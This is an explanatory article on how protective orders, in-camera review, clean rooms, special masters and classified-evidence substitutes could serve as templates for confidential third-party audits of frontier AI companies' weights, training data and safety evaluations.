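# Protective orders and in-camera review as templates for confidential AI auditing

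## What does it mean to inspect something that stays secret?

Protective orders and in-camera review let someone examine secret material without making it public. A protective order is a court order that lets named people see the material for one purpose, on stated conditions, under threat of sanctions. In an in-camera review, a judge reads the disputed material privately, usually without the party seeking it present. Courts routinely use both in disputes over source code, chemical formulas and government files, and patent offices, trade agencies and regulators have created similar procedures.

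At most of the leading AI companies, nobody outside can read the numbers that make up a model, the data it learned from, or the full record of the company's own safety tests. Pressure to let outsiders check has grown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Whether protective orders and in-camera review can be adapted for this depends on how the law defines a secret and on who has to trust whom.

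### A kind of property that publication destroys

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify. The protection is limited, however, because a rival who discovers the secret independently or reverse engineers a product has done nothing improper.

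A trade secret loses its protection once it is published, unlike a patent, which is granted in exchange for publication. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading statement of this rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. The Court held that such data could be property, so a company's safety tests can be a trade secret. It also held that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. The Court thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data after disclosure, because the data's value lay in having it when competitors did not.

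Money can compensate for that loss afterwards, but no court order can make a competitor forget what it has learned. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that facts an employee has memorised may also be trade secrets. An inspector who has studied a secret method can return every page and still remember the method.

Confidential inspection is possible because, under the *Monsanto* rule, the owner loses the right only when the secret reaches people who have no duty of confidence. If the owner shows it to someone who has such a duty, it remains a secret, and under the United States Code that person commits misappropriation by disclosing or using it without consent. Many people can therefore know a trade secret, provided each of them has accepted the duty first.

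Legal protection for secret data can also depend on what the government promised when it received the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that qualified as trade secrets. The U.S. Supreme Court held that breaking that guarantee later could amount to a taking of property that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after October 1978, when the law expressly allowed disclosure.

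### Four roles

When one software company sues another for copying, the accused company is the holder, because it has the secret code the other side wants to examine. The inspector is the expert who reads the code for the accuser. The judge is the neutral decision-maker, who rules on what the expert may see and punishes leaks. The public never reads the code but has to rely on the result.

Arrangements differ mostly in who fills these roles and which are left unfilled. In an in-camera review, the judge is both inspector and neutral. A merger has a holder and an inspector but hardly any public, since the buyer wants the information for its own decision. AI auditing tends to lack a neutral. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers typically grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that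 developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of audits. The developer, as holder, then decides questions that a judge would decide in court.

### The devices, and three things called a clean room

The New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1989), that state's version of a model law, requires judges to use reasonable means to keep an alleged trade secret confidential. These may include protective orders, in-camera hearings, orders against disclosure, and sealing, which keeps a court filing out of the public record.

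A protective order applies during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant information from the other. The federal rule, as quoted in *Biazari v. Capital Safety, Inc. et al*, lets a judge order that a trade secret be revealed "only in a specified way". The holder usually marks its own material with a level of confidentiality, a step called designation, and has to justify the marking if the other side objects. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide from the research and education agency of the US federal courts, explains that these orders are attractive because parties hand over more when the material will not be made public. When a government agency issues such an order in its own proceeding, lawyers call it an administrative protective order.

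In-camera review is common in freedom-of-information cases, where a government agency wants to withhold a record and a requester doubts its reasons. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In Camera Inspection*, the judge reads the full version and decides whether the agency's claim is valid. If there are many records, the judge may read only a sample.

A special master is a person a court appoints to do part of its work, often because the case needs technical knowledge or has too many document disputes for one judge. According to the Federal Judicial Center, special masters can take evidence, hold hearings and issue orders, and the parties normally pay the fee. The judge may reject a master's recommendations and must consider the issues afresh if a party objects to the report.

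"Clean room" is a more slippery term, because people use it for three arrangements that guard against different things.

- A secure review room is a supervised place where an inspector can examine the secret on the holder's equipment but cannot freely copy it. In the 2013 case *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, a federal court in California approved rules under which the plaintiff's reviewers had to read Apple's source code, and even take their notes, on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied, with no mobile phones. The room limits what leaves on paper or disk. It does nothing about memory.
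- In reverse engineering, a clean room means separated teams. One group studies a rival's product and writes a description of what it does, a lawyer checks the description for copied material, and a second group that has never seen the original builds a new product from the description alone. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to imitate the basic start-up software of IBM's personal computer. The separation protects the people building the copy from an accusation of copying, and does little for the owner's secrecy.
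- In a merger, a clean team is a separated group that reads the other company's secrets and passes on only filtered findings. Staff of the FTC, the US Federal Trade Commission, advise companies to keep anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning off the team, and to have lawyers check its reports, with the sensitive figures blinded and aggregated, before other business staff read them.

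The secure review room and the merger clean team matter most for AI audits. They are easy to combine, because a small group can work in the room and share only its conclusions with people outside.

### What an AI auditor wants to see

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up a trained AI model together with the code that runs them. Reading them would tell a person almost nothing, so an auditor mostly wants to run the model and test it. The auditor might send it questions, watch its internal activity as it answers, switch off its safeguards, or train it a little further to see which abilities appear. Brundage and colleagues argue that finding an upper bound on a system's risks requires testing versions without safeguards. Auditors may also ask for several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Of the three materials, weights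 are the worst to lose because they are nearly the product itself. A thief who had them and suitable computers could run the model without the company's permission or its safeguards.

Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which the model learned. Nobody will read the whole collection, so the auditor wants to search it and count what it contains. The auditor might check whether it includes a certain novel, how many medical records it holds, or whether it includes questions from a safety test, which would mean the model was trained on the answers. The collection also holds information about people who are not party to any audit, and privacy law may restrict who can look at some of it, even if the company allows it.

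Internal safety evaluations are a company's own tests and records of a model's dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and safeguards. They are the closest AI equivalent to Monsanto's pesticide data. An auditor can read them, but will also want to question the staff who wrote them and repeat some of the tests, because a report can accurately describe a test that someone picked because it came out well. If the evaluations leaked, some pages would merely embarrass the company, while others could show an attacker where the safeguards are weak.

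### Why publication does not replace inspection

Companies could publish some of what outsiders need to know, and Brundage and colleagues think companies could and should disclose more than they do. But Brundage and colleagues also argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the details are legitimately confidential, some would help criminals defeat safeguards or build weapons, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Even if none of the material were dangerous, readers of a company's own account could not tell what it left out.

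The paper proposes "frontier AI auditing", in which third parties with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verify frontier developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Frontier systems are general-purpose AI systems no more than a year behind the best. The paper's four assurance levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

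| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What can slip past | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a small amount of internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
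| 2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of model internals, unredacted safety documents, some training data, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
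| 4, very high | Continuous; short-notice inspections, hardware checks, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The important change comes between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so the audit can find mistakes and sloppiness but will probably miss fraud. From level 3, the auditor tries not to rely on that assumption, and an outsider must see much more secret material.

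The cost figures are loose guesses, which the paper labels as highly uncertain. Many of its nearly fifty contributors are at organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote auditing, so their support for more auditing is unsurprising. The table is still useful because it shows what access could support each kind of conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and want the developers of the most advanced systems to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable immediately, and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if people invested in standard methods and in protocols for protecting intellectual property. Courts and agencies have been writing such protective protocols for decades.

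### Five tests

Depth of access comes first, because the other tests hardly matter if the inspector could not have found the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, uses a scale that separates watching a model's behaviour, reading documents about it, seeing part of its internals (grey-box access) and seeing all of them (white-box access). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives the whole system the lowest of four ratings if lack of access prevents the assessor from rating even one item. That may be too strict for practical use, but it stops a company from earning a good rating on only the parts it chose to show. Access to people matters too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as an auditor with none, and needs above all to talk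 to staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a voluntary standard for evaluators that covers systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the people who built the system.

The second test is leak risk, meaning what could get out and how much harm it would do. A model order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, guards against public disclosure and use for any purpose outside the lawsuit. Misuse without public disclosure is easy to overlook. For example, an auditor who works for several AI companies could take a good idea from one to another without publishing it.

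An inspector's independence depends partly on money. Brundage and colleagues want payment that does not depend on the result, but they admit this is not enough, because an auditor may still go easy on a company in the hope of being rehired. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist AI auditor could find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier AI companies. Independence also depends on technical safeguards, since a holder that can watch the inspector's tests can prepare the model for them.

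The fourth test is the resources and time a review takes, and each constrains the other. Careful review is slow. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes an appeals court's warning that in-camera inspection takes effort and resources and that judges should not resort to it routinely. AI companies change their systems constantly, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the parties argue over access for a year, the findings will often describe a model that the company has already replaced.

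Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, with the confidential passages removed. Who makes those cuts is open to dispute. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". At a minimum, the public version has to state how much the inspector saw, because "We found no problem" is a much stronger finding from a team that had the weights, the records and the staff for six months than from one that spent three weeks sending questions to the model.

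## How does a protective order let an opponent read secret source code?

Source code is the human-readable text of a computer program, and it is often the most important evidence in a software lawsuit. A company accused of infringing a patent usually cannot withhold its code merely because the code is secret, since the accuser may have no other way to prove what the program does. But the accuser may also be a direct competitor, so American federal courts let the accuser's outside lawyers and experts read the code while keeping it from the accuser's own staff.

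Many cases start from the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a form from the Northern District of California, the federal trial court for San Francisco and Silicon Valley. According to one of the court's rulings, the form applies in its patent cases unless the judge enters a different order. Bob Zeidman, an expert witness in software cases, criticizes the form and calls it a de facto national standard in IPWatchdog's *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026).

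### Good cause, mostly by agreement

Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a protective order for "good cause". In principle, this standard is hard to meet. Reagan cites appeals court rulings that require whoever wants secrecy to show the specific harm that disclosing each document would cause.

Hardly anyone does this at the start of a software case. Both sides usually have secrets, so their lawyers negotiate an order and ask the judge to sign it. In *Philips North America LLC v. Global Medical Imaging, LLC* (N.D. Ill. 2022), a dispute between competitors in medical imaging, the judge found good cause with little discussion because both companies wanted an order and such orders are standard in trade secret cases. The rest of the 16-page ruling dealt with details the companies could not settle, such as how many pages an expert could print.

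When the parties agree to a protective order, they postpone the document-by-document test until someone disputes a label. Until then, the other side must treat the material as its holder has marked it.

### Three levels of secrecy

The California form has two levels of confidentiality, plus an optional third for source code.

| Label | What qualifies | Who on the other side may read it |
|---|---|---|
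| Confidential | Anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c) | Outside lawyers; experts; company staff and in-house lawyers who need it for the case |
| Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only | Material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder measures could not avoid | Outside lawyers; vetted experts; in some cases a vetted in-house lawyer |
| Highly Confidential – Source Code | Code, formulas, specifications or schematics that carry the same risk | Outside lawyers and vetted experts |

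The holder must mark each page that contains protected material and, where practical, mark only the parts that qualify. The form prohibits "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized designations", and a holder who marks material without justification risks sanctions.

An opponent who thinks a label is too strict sends a written notice, and the two sides must start discussing it by voice within 14 days. If they cannot agree, the holder must ask the court to keep the label. The deadline is 21 days after the notice or 14 days after both sides agree that talks have failed, whichever comes first. A holder who misses it loses the label automatically. The holder must persuade the judge that the label is justified, and everyone must keep respecting it until the judge rules.

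Under the Northern District of West Virginia's *Protective Order*, the holder has 14 days to reconsider a challenged label, and if it keeps the label, the opponent has to go to court. A careless label therefore stays in place until the opponent spends money on a motion, whereas in California it lapses if the holder doesn't reply to a challenge. This gives holders in West Virginia less reason to label carefully.

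### Who may not look

A rival's engineers and executives are easy to exclude, because they could use the code right away. The decision is harder for the rival's in-house lawyers. They owe the court the same duties as outside lawyers, but even an honest lawyer might draw on what they remember of the code when a colleague asks for advice.

The leading case is *U.S. Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent and trade cases. U.S. Steel's in-house lawyers wanted confidential information about other steel producers. The trade court accepted that these lawyers took no part in competitive decisions, but it still denied them access because it thought nobody could keep several volumes of such information separate from everything else they knew. It also assumed that in-house lawyers would eventually move into other jobs at the company.

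The Federal Circuit held that a court may not exclude lawyers merely because they work in-house. Some outside lawyers also have long and close relationships with a client, or even sit on its board. The court must look at what each lawyer does, especially whether the lawyer is involved in "competitive decisionmaking". The term means advising on or taking part in a client's decisions, such as those about prices or product design, when the client makes them in light of similar information about a competitor.

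In dissent, Judge Nichols warned that inquiries into individual lawyers would make lawsuits longer and more expensive, and suggested that a neutral expert could read the documents for the court instead. Later disputes partly support his warning. In the Philips case, the companies argued over how to define competitive decision-making before either had examined the other's chosen lawyer. One side proposed a definition that omitted the reference to information about a competitor, so it could have covered almost any decision about customers. The judge rejected it and put no definition in the order.

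In the Ninth Circuit case *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp* (1992), Brown Bag accused Symantec of copying its outlining program. Brown Bag's outside lawyers withdrew, and a newly hired in-house lawyer took over. A magistrate judge barred that lawyer from reading Symantec's source code and development plans, and told Brown Bag to hire an independent consultant to read them. If the consultant thought the lawyer needed something, Brown Bag could ask the court for it item by item. The Ninth Circuit upheld the arrangement after weighing the risk that Symantec's secrets would be disclosed by accident against the risk that secrecy would damage Brown Bag's case. A federal court in California weighed the same risks in *Javo Beverage Co. Inc. v. California Extraction Ventures Inc* (2020).

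Experts face closer vetting. Under the California form, an expert cannot be a past or current employee of either party or of a party's competitor, or expect to become one. Before an expert sees anything at the two higher levels, the side hiring them must send the holder:

- the expert's name, city, résumé and current employers;
- everyone who has paid for the expert's work in the field in the past five years;
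- every case in which the expert has testified in that time.

The holder has 14 days to object in writing. If talks fail, the hiring side has to ask the court for permission, but the holder must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need.

This definition leaves a good supply of experts because there are so many programmers. But if it were applied literally to an audit of a frontier AI company, it would exclude anyone who had ever worked for a competing developer, probably including many of the people best able to do the audit.

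### Bars on later work

Suppose a lawyer reads a rival's code during a lawsuit and also drafts the client's patent applications. Without disclosing anything, the lawyer could word a pending application so that it covers the rival's product. To prevent this, many protective orders contain a prosecution bar, which stops people who have seen the secrets from working on related patents for a time. ("Prosecution" here means obtaining a patent, and has nothing to do with criminal law.)

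The governing decision is the Federal Circuit's 2010 ruling in *In re Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas*. A company called Island had sued Deutsche Bank over three patents on a financial service and had nineteen related applications pending. The trial court barred Island's trial lawyers from patent work in the area but exempted its lead lawyer. The Federal Circuit told the trial court to reconsider the exemption, quoting an earlier case's observation that "it is very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize" what it has learned.

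Under the decision, a party that wants a bar must show that its length, its subject matter, the activities it forbids and the information that triggers it all reasonably fit the risk. Unreleased technology might justify a bar, but financial data normally would not, because it is of little use in writing a patent. A lawyer who wants an exemption must show that their patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decision-making on the subject, and that losing the lawyer would hurt the client more than accidental use of the secret would hurt the rival. Someone who only files paperwork is probably more likely to meet this test than a lawyer who decides what the patents should claim, who would probably fail it.

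The California form's optional bar lasts until two years after the case ends. It stops people from drafting or amending patent claims but lets them challenge patents. Experts can face restrictions too. Andrew Schulman, a lawyer and software engineer who examines code for lawsuits, mentions one company's attempt to bar an opposing expert from similar work for four years. He points out in *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner* (2019) that such terms would soon shrink the supply of experts on which patent cases depend.

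### A week in the review room

Suppose a video company accuses a competitor of infringing its video compression patent. The case is invented, but the terms come from real orders and disputes.

The accuser's lawyers send the competitor their expert's details. Two weeks pass without an objection, and the expert signs an undertaking to obey the order. The lawyers then give notice that the expert will arrive the following Monday. The California form sets no notice period, so the parties have to agree on one. The Central District of California's 2011 order in *In re Toyota Motor Corp.*, the litigation over cars that accelerated without warning, called for a written request and "reasonable notice". The lawyers also send a list of the search and analysis tools the expert needs, because the expert can't load any onto the machine. The Philips order requires the holder to promptly install whatever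 is reasonably necessary.

On Monday the expert flies to the office of the competitor's law firm, signs the log, and leaves their phone and laptop outside the review room. The room has a computer that isn't connected to the internet or any other machine. Someone from the law firm watches the expert work. The California form allows this monitoring only to prevent copying, though orders differ on whether the observer may follow what the expert types. The expert finds the compression functions and takes notes by hand.

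An expert reviewing the code may find an unfamiliar function name, which would prove little if it belonged to a public standard. To check, the expert writes the name on paper, looks it up on a laptop in another room and copies out the answer, because the review computer can't be used to search the web. Schulman describes this routine and concedes that the search itself can leak information, since a function name may be confidential.

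On Wednesday the expert writes a short script to find every file that uses the function. Saving the script would help on the next visit, but the Philips judge refused to allow that because stored tools might create a security risk and nobody had cited another order allowing them. In *VideoShare LLC v. Meta Platforms*, an expert's script left a text file on the review computer. VideoShare asked the court to make Meta hand over the file, while Meta argued that creating it had violated the protective order.

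On Thursday the expert chooses what to print. The California form allows paper copies only of limited portions that the lawyers reasonably need for court papers, expert reports, depositions or trial. Nobody may print code simply to read it somewhere more comfortable. The form has no page limit, but parties and judges often add one:

- The Philips order allowed 50 consecutive pages and 500 in total, and presumed that any larger request was unreasonable.
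- In a case against Facebook over four patents, a federal judge in Texas set initial limits of 25 consecutive pages and 250 in total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Judge Albright Rules on Disputed Source Code Protocol*.
- A case between two memory-chip makers, Yangtze Memory Technologies and Micron, had a limit of 1,500 pages, as Crouch (2025) reports.

The expert wants to print a 60-page section of the code but cuts it to 48 pages because of the Philips limits. If the competitor objects that this is still too much, the accuser bears the burden of persuasion on whether the printing is justified, as the court confirmed in *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. The competitor still has to justify its confidentiality labels.

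The expert flies home on Friday with handwritten notes and no code. The competitor's lawyers check the chosen pages, number and label them, and send them out. VideoShare complained that Meta wanted five business days for this step and would not shorten it to three. If the imaginary competitor also takes five and nobody objects to anything, the 48 pages reach the accuser's outside lawyers on the following Thursday, 31 days after those lawyers first named their expert.

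The lawyers lock the pages away, record who reads them, and may not scan them. If the expert quotes the code in a report, the report becomes as secret as the code. The video company's executives have paid for the report but can read only a redacted version.

Within 60 days after the case and any appeals end, the lawyers must return or destroy the material and certify in writing that they have done so. They may keep an archive of court papers, expert reports and their own work, even where these contain secrets. Their duty of confidence continues until the holder or a court releases them from it.

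### What happens to people who break the order

A judge can directly punish someone who violates a protective order, whereas a company injured by a breach of an ordinary confidentiality agreement has to sue for damages. Experts and others who sign the California undertaking acknowledge that they could be held in contempt of court, and fined or jailed, for a breach. They also agree that the court keeps its power over them after the case ends, and they name an agent in California to receive legal papers for them, which matters when an expert lives elsewhere.

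The West Virginia form also provides for the sanctions in Rule 37(b). Under that rule, a judge can bar an offending party from using certain evidence, treat a disputed fact as settled against it or, in a serious case, dismiss its claims. The judge will normally also make the offender pay the legal fees that its breach caused. These sanctions are a serious threat to a company that wants to win its lawsuit, but an expert has no claims to lose, so the main threats to an expert are contempt and a ruined career.

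Judges put a lot of trust in these penalties. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese state-owned company on a US export restriction list, sued Micron for patent infringement and asked for 73 printed pages of code from Micron's most advanced products. Micron warned that the code could reach people who should not have it, and accused Yangtze of recruiting its engineers to obtain trade secrets. The magistrate judge allowed the printing, calling the request "thoughtful and focused" and the order's protections strong. According to Nixon Peabody's *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (2025), only outside lawyers, experts and court staff could see the code, not the companies' own employees or officers.

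The Federal Circuit declined to intervene in *In re Micron Technology Inc* (2025). It called the danger Micron alleged "conjecture that an individual might violate the protective order" and face sanctions for it. The US Supreme Court also rejected Micron's request, according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Micron's Mandamus Bid To Protect Source Code* (2025).

The ruling supports protective orders less strongly than it may seem to. Micron asked for an emergency remedy that appeals courts grant only when a trial judge has clearly erred, so the Federal Circuit did not have to decide whether the pages were safe. Sanctions also come after a leak, so although they give a lawyer in California good reason to be careful, they cannot get 73 pages back from a chip factory in China.

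### Precaution or obstruction?

People who review code under these orders complain that strict terms can give the holder an advantage beyond protecting its secrets. Loren and Johnson-Laird (2012), a law professor and a computer scientist, were already writing about "the overly-protective order" in *Computer Software-Related Litigation*. Schulman thinks that the terms have become stricter, and that holders sometimes insist on them to make the other side's review slow and expensive. Some law firms ban coffee from the room or require a lengthy sign-out for a toilet break, and a few relax the rules when their client is not watching. Printing requests give the holder an early look at the other side's case. At trial, the holder's lawyers can ask the expert why the opinion rests on such a limited view of the code.

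Schulman accepts that there are good reasons for many of the restrictions. Web searches can leak code, people mislay printouts, and a company that is careless with its code in one lawsuit may struggle to claim it as a trade secret in the next. But Schulman objects that companies treat all their code as secret, although much of it may be open source and they often do not know which parts are valuable. Schulman thinks a signed confidentiality agreement, enforceable through contempt of court, would achieve most of the same protection. Schulman works under these orders for a living and offers anecdotes, not a count of how often obstruction happens. Still, the motive for obstruction is plausible, and the code holder's lawyers help write the terms.

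The problem is worst when lawyers use a patent-case form in a copyright case. An expert in a patent case compares one body of code with the wording of a patent, but an expert in a copyright case has to compare two bodies of code with each other, and often with public code, to see who copied from whom. DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders* argues that patent-style restrictions make this nearly impossible. Schulman describes orders that left the two programs on separate offline computers in different cities. Some copyright orders avoid this by letting experts keep the code at their own offices.

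Zeidman has a similar complaint about restrictions on tools. One comparison tool he uses sends matching fragments of code to Google, in alphabetical order and over an encrypted connection, to check whether they come from a public source. Without that check, an expert might mistake two companies' use of the same free software for theft. In one of Zeidman's cases, the other side accepted a long list of programs that could all connect to the internet and objected only to the comparison tool. The judge barred the tool, even though the review computer had no internet connection.

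AI tools now raise the same difficulty, because confidential material could end up with a company that stores what users type or trains its models on it. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counted at least five federal trial courts that had issued or analysed restrictions on such tools between 2025 and early 2026. A model that runs entirely on the review computer would avoid that particular risk. Schulman replied to Zeidman's article with a sample analysis of public code, which a small model had produced on a single machine using software that Schulman is helping to develop. An expert could use that software in a real case only if the code's holder agreed to install it or a judge ordered its installation.

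## When does a neutral person read the secret and report only a finding?

A protective order lets the opponent's own expert review the secret material. When a secret is too sensitive for that, or the other side has nobody who qualifies, a court can turn to a neutral reader, as Judge Nichols proposed in the U.S. Steel case. A judge can read the material in private or appoint someone with more time or technical knowledge. British courts also let a security-cleared lawyer argue for an excluded party. Companies use a similar private arrangement called a clean team.

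Each arrangement keeps the secret from the people most able to exploit it. Those people often know what to look for, so whoever reads the material instead may miss things or come to accept the holder's description of it.

### Getting a judge to look

A judge won't necessarily read someone's confidential papers just because the other side asks. *United States v. Zolin* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, is the leading case on what the other side must show first. The U.S. Internal Revenue Service was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, and wanted two tape recordings held by a court clerk. The Church objected that the tapes contained conversations with lawyers, which the law normally protects from disclosure. The agency replied that this protection does not cover conversations that further a future crime or fraud, and urged the trial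 judge to listen to the tapes before ruling.

The Ninth Circuit had required evidence of crime or fraud that was independent of the tapes. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because many blatant abuses of the privilege would be impossible to prove without examining the conversations. It also held that letting a judge examine the material does not end its protection. But the Court worried about "groundless fishing expeditions" and about the burden on judges, who might have to work through large records "without open adversarial guidance by the parties". It therefore required anyone who wants the review to offer facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the review may turn up evidence of the crime or fraud.

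The Court said this threshold need not be strict, since a private reading intrudes less than disclosure. Meeting it does not guarantee a review, because the judge still considers how much there is to read, how much the material matters to the case, and how likely it is to settle the question.

The tax agency also had partial transcripts of the tapes from a confidential source. The Church argued that allowing such evidence would encourage people to extract secrets from disaffected employees, but the Court allowed it, provided that it was lawfully obtained and not itself privileged. The ruling concerns conversations with lawyers, so it does not directly govern trade secrets, but the same approach would suit an AI audit. A former employee's partial account of a suppressed safety test could justify a neutral review, while a critic's general suspicion would not be enough.

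### Making the holder itemise

In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), Judge Wilkey explained why a judge reading the documents alone is a weak check. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for the US Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, citing three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Its only evidence about the contents was an official's sworn opinion that the documents were exempt, which the trial court accepted.

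Vaughn could not dispute the official's description of the documents because he had never seen them. The appeals court could have read them, but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and Wilkey thought it unreasonable to expect a judge to examine that many pages as thoroughly as an interested party would. The procedure also gave agencies a reason to exaggerate, since they lost little by claiming that everything was exempt. If there were enough documents, an agency could show the judge a few passages that clearly qualified and hope the rest went unread.

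The court's remedy, now known as a Vaughn index, shifts more of the work to the agency holding the secret. The agency must divide the material into manageable parts and give a specific reason for each part it withholds. The reasons must be detailed, but they need not reveal the secret. The two sides then drop the items they agree on, and the judge rules on the rest one by one.

An AI company's index might list a 40-page test report and state that the company withheld pages 12 to 19 because they contain prompts that defeat a safeguard, and a table on page 30 because it reveals the size of the training run. An outsider could ask why the other 31 pages were missing. Without the index, the outsider might not know that the report existed. Judges do not always require an index. The Department of Justice summarises a case in which a court held that private review and written opinions had already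 served the purpose of an index.

### Summaries that stand in for evidence

Sometimes a person without access to a secret needs its substance as well as a ruling on it. In American criminal trials involving classified information, for example, defendants may need the information itself, or they may threaten to reveal it so that prosecutors drop the case, a tactic known as graymail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), Congress passed the act in 1980 to deal with both problems.

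Before trial, the judge may let prosecutors delete classified passages, replace them with a summary, or admit the facts that the passages would tend to prove. Prosecutors can argue for this in a private submission to the judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) explains that the defendant has no say in whether the substitute is good enough. At the trial stage, the judge must accept a substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". Courts have also required the wording to be neutral.

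A judge may find it hard to tell whether a summary of classified evidence would serve the defence as well as the original. Suppose a classified message records that the main witness changed their story twice. A summary saying that the witness "gave several statements" would be accurate but almost useless to the defence. A judge who has not planned the cross-examination could easily approve it.

If the judge rejects a substitute, the government can still keep the information secret, but doing so ends or weakens its case. The Attorney General files a sworn objection, and the judge must then forbid the defendant to disclose the information. The judge must also dismiss the charges or, if dismissal would not serve the interests of justice, give the defendant some other relief, such as dropping particular charges or ruling against the government on the issue that the information concerns. An audit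 agreement could attach a similar consequence to secrecy without needing a court. If the company refused to show a record, the auditor would treat the safety claim that depends on it as unproven.

The act does not apply to civil lawsuits. In those cases, if the government successfully asserts that evidence is a state secret, the court cannot order its disclosure, and some claims fail as a result.

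Defence lawyers with security clearance can sometimes read classified material that their clients cannot. In the prosecution for the bombings of US embassies in East Africa, one defendant's lawyers obtained clearance, but the defendant did not. An appeals court upheld an order that kept the lawyers from telling the defendant everything they had learned, partly because they could still discuss the relevant facts with their client.

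### Masters and court-appointed experts

Most judges lack the skills to read source code or test logs. A federal judge can appoint a special master under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to do some of the judge's work, or an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to give evidence.

Besides any duties that the parties agree to, masters can handle matters before or after trial that the judge cannot deal with quickly or effectively. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States*, the order appointing a master has to state:

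- the master's duties and the limits of their authority;
- which private conversations the master may have with one side or with the judge;
- how the court will review the findings;
- how much the master will earn.

The item about private conversations matters most when one side holds a secret. A master examining software may need that side's engineers to explain it, and the other side's lawyer might overhear something valuable if allowed in the room. But if the lawyer is kept out, the master hears only the engineers' explanation. Recording the conversation would at least let a judge check it later.

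A judge must consider a master's findings afresh when a party objects. Whitehair (2016), in *Research on Fed. R. Civ. P. 53*, traces this duty to 2003, when it replaced a test of whether the findings were "clearly erroneous". The stricter check protects the objecting party, but the judge may then need to understand the secret, which would use up some of the time that appointing a master was supposed to save.

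According to the National Institute of Justice, a Rule 706 expert must tell the parties any findings, and either side may question the expert before trial and cross-examine the expert in court. The judge sets reasonable pay. In most civil cases the parties share the bill as the judge directs, so the expert does not depend on one side for the fee.

When a case involves secret evidence, outside lawyers who have signed a protective order could cross-examine the neutral in a closed courtroom. This would suit technical disputes well, because the neutral would have to defend the method as well as report the result.

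Judges seldom appoint their own experts, although the drafters of the evidence rules, quoted by the Federal Judicial Center, called a judge's inherent power to do so "virtually unquestioned". The Office of Justice Programs' *Court Appointed Experts* summarises a survey of active federal trial judges, who regarded such appointments as extraordinary and suitable only in the rare cases where the parties' own evidence had failed to inform the court. Judges also had trouble arranging payment and did not always recognise the need for help. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) also describes these appointments as rare. Sidak, who had recently served as a neutral expert for Judge Richard Posner, favours wider use.

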